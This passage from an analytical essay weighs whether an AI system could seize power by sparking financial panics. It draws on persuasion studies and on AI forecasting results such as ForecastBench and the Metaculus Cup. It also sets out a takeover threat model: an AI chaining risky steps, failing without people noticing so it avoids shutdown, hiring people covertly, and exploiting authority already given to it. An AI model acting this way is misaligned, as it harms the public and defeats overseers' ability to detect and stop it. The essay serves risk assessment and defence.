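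The participants also had little at stake and had volunteered to talk to a stranger, unlike a company deciding whether to move $100 million out of a bank. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI may be unable to reach its intended audience, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. They are less hopeful that people will dismiss arguments they know came from AI, since research has not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive.

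The study's main limitation as evidence about starting a bank run, though, is that it measured people's opinions of a policy, not what they expected other people to do. A thousand secret conversations could make depositors doubt their bank without making that doubt common knowledge. The conversations might come close to doing so if everyone knew that everyone else was consulting the same adviser, as was partly true of the start-ups at Silicon Valley Bank. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, and if one popular chatbot told its users to withdraw their money, they could reasonably guess that it was telling others the same.

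An actor can also influence expectations without talking to anyone. A visible, well-informed trader can persuade others by risking money, and a central bank's promises are credible when it can pay for them. Both depend on resources or a reputation that an AI system would first have to acquire. Accurate forecasts are one way to earn a reputation. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets, because some of its customers use them to trade.

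### How well can AI forecast?

Superforecasters are people who have predicted events with exceptional accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its test. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. One developer used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, but this was far from typical, as it was the sixth-best return in that market's history.

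Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself lists the old human data as a caveat. *Not So Fast* also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market data and matched the market without beating it.

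Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether forecasters beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, where they can see the current price. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse than the price. After an adjustment for the large number of tests, none had beaten it. A system that adds little information to market prices would struggle to find a fragile bank that is priced as safe.

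Live comparisons with professionals also favoured humans until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests. But the last contest was in spring 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says he now thinks AI is close to skilled humans, though he compares the tournaments to exhibition matches.

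Even a forecaster that beat everyone on these tests might be bad at influencing events. The usual question is whether something will happen, but someone deciding what to announce has to know what would happen after each possible announcement, including ones nobody has tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts whom the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

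A correct answer to a conditional question can also be misleading, because banks that fail after a warning may have been weak anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can identify real causes in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. They can't do this with a real banking system. Long-range forecasts are hard to test because researchers would have to wait decades for the results.

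Studies have found that AI can change one person's opinion in a conversation and can forecast many events about as well as very good human forecasters. These findings don't show that it can predict how a crowd will react to the AI's statements, or that it can make thousands of people change their expectations of one another at once.

### Breaking is easier than building

The fourth premise fits panics better than government. A depositor who joins a run makes one decision, which protects her whether or not the bank would have survived. Someone who wants to rule needs people to keep obeying, working and paying taxes for years, and they get new evidence every day about whether to continue. Merton's rumour could destroy a bank in two days, but building a bank requires trained staff and good borrowers, which a rumour can't supply.

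Some lasting arrangements rest on expectations. People accept banknotes because they expect others to accept them, and many firms use the same software because their customers and suppliers use it. An AI system might become the standard adviser to banks or ministries in this way, and each new user would make it harder for the others to leave. But the system would usually have to be useful first, so this route is slower than a panic and gives people more time to notice what is happening.

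An AI system might also gain from destruction alone, if that weakened the people who could stop the system. This would be risky for a system that depends on a working economy for electricity and spare parts. It also couldn't be sure of gaining from the disorder, as Soros's losses in Russia showed.

### What defenders can do first

Defenders can often remove the fragility by insuring deposits, letting a currency float, or temporarily closing a bank or stock exchange during a panic. Barak and Edelman expect people to have powerful AI tools of their own, which could protect computer systems and detect misinformation. A regulator with such tools might find fragile banks before an attacker did, since it can demand records that banks don't publish.

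Defenders still often act too late. The government guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits three days after the run on it. Floating a currency protects it only if the government does so before traders have placed their bets. By the afternoon of Black Wednesday, leaving the ERM was what the speculators were waiting for. Governments may put off the remedy because it is costly or unpopular, even after a clear warning like the one Treasury officials gave in 1985.

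Speed matters less when protections are in place before a crisis. Insurance works automatically, so it would be as useful against an AI system that spread a thousand rumours an hour as against one malicious journalist. But it covers only a few kinds of fragility. Nobody can insure an army against a collapse of loyalty, though clear rules about who commands it may help. Defenders also have to think of every possible target, because an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected.

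### From one success to lasting control

The argument depends most on the sixth premise, because a takeover would probably need many steps. If an AI system needs ten successes in a row and each has an 80% chance, it has about an 11% chance of completing them all. If it could retry every failed step without penalty, it would eventually succeed. If each failure instead carried a 50% chance that people would shut the system down, its overall chance would be about 31%. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it can fail without people noticing.

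Soros's success in 1992 also drew more attention from other traders, but within a year European governments had widened the ERM's bands, which left little to attack. A trader can move on to another currency, but an AI system seeking control over a whole society might have fewer alternatives, and people who had seen it cause one crisis would be watching for another.

A power-seeking system would not need a fixed plan, however. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, an AI might respond to each crisis as it came, keep whatever money and access it gained, and end up in control by a route neither it nor anyone else had foreseen.

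The comparison depends on the system being as good at politics as Stockfish is at chess. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can practise by playing the same position millions of times. Barak and Edelman point out that real-world situations can't be replayed like this. They add that the longer the tasks a system trains on, the less it has to learn from. If every step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. Developers have since had more success in training AI on long tasks than Barak and Edelman expected, but mostly on work such as programming, where a computer can check the result and start again.

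Profit is also different from control. Soros's gains made him famous and let him buy assets and fund causes, but they did not let him set British interest rates. An AI system with a billion dollars could rent computers and hire people, possibly without their knowing who employed them. But it would still rely on banks to hold its money and courts to protect its property, and a government could freeze its accounts.

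The more authority people had already given an AI, the fewer steps it would need to gain power. A system that could only talk would have to acquire money, allies and legal protection one after another. One that already managed a bank's payments, traded for a large fund or advised most of a government's ministers would start much further along, and would not have had to persuade or deceive anyone to get there.
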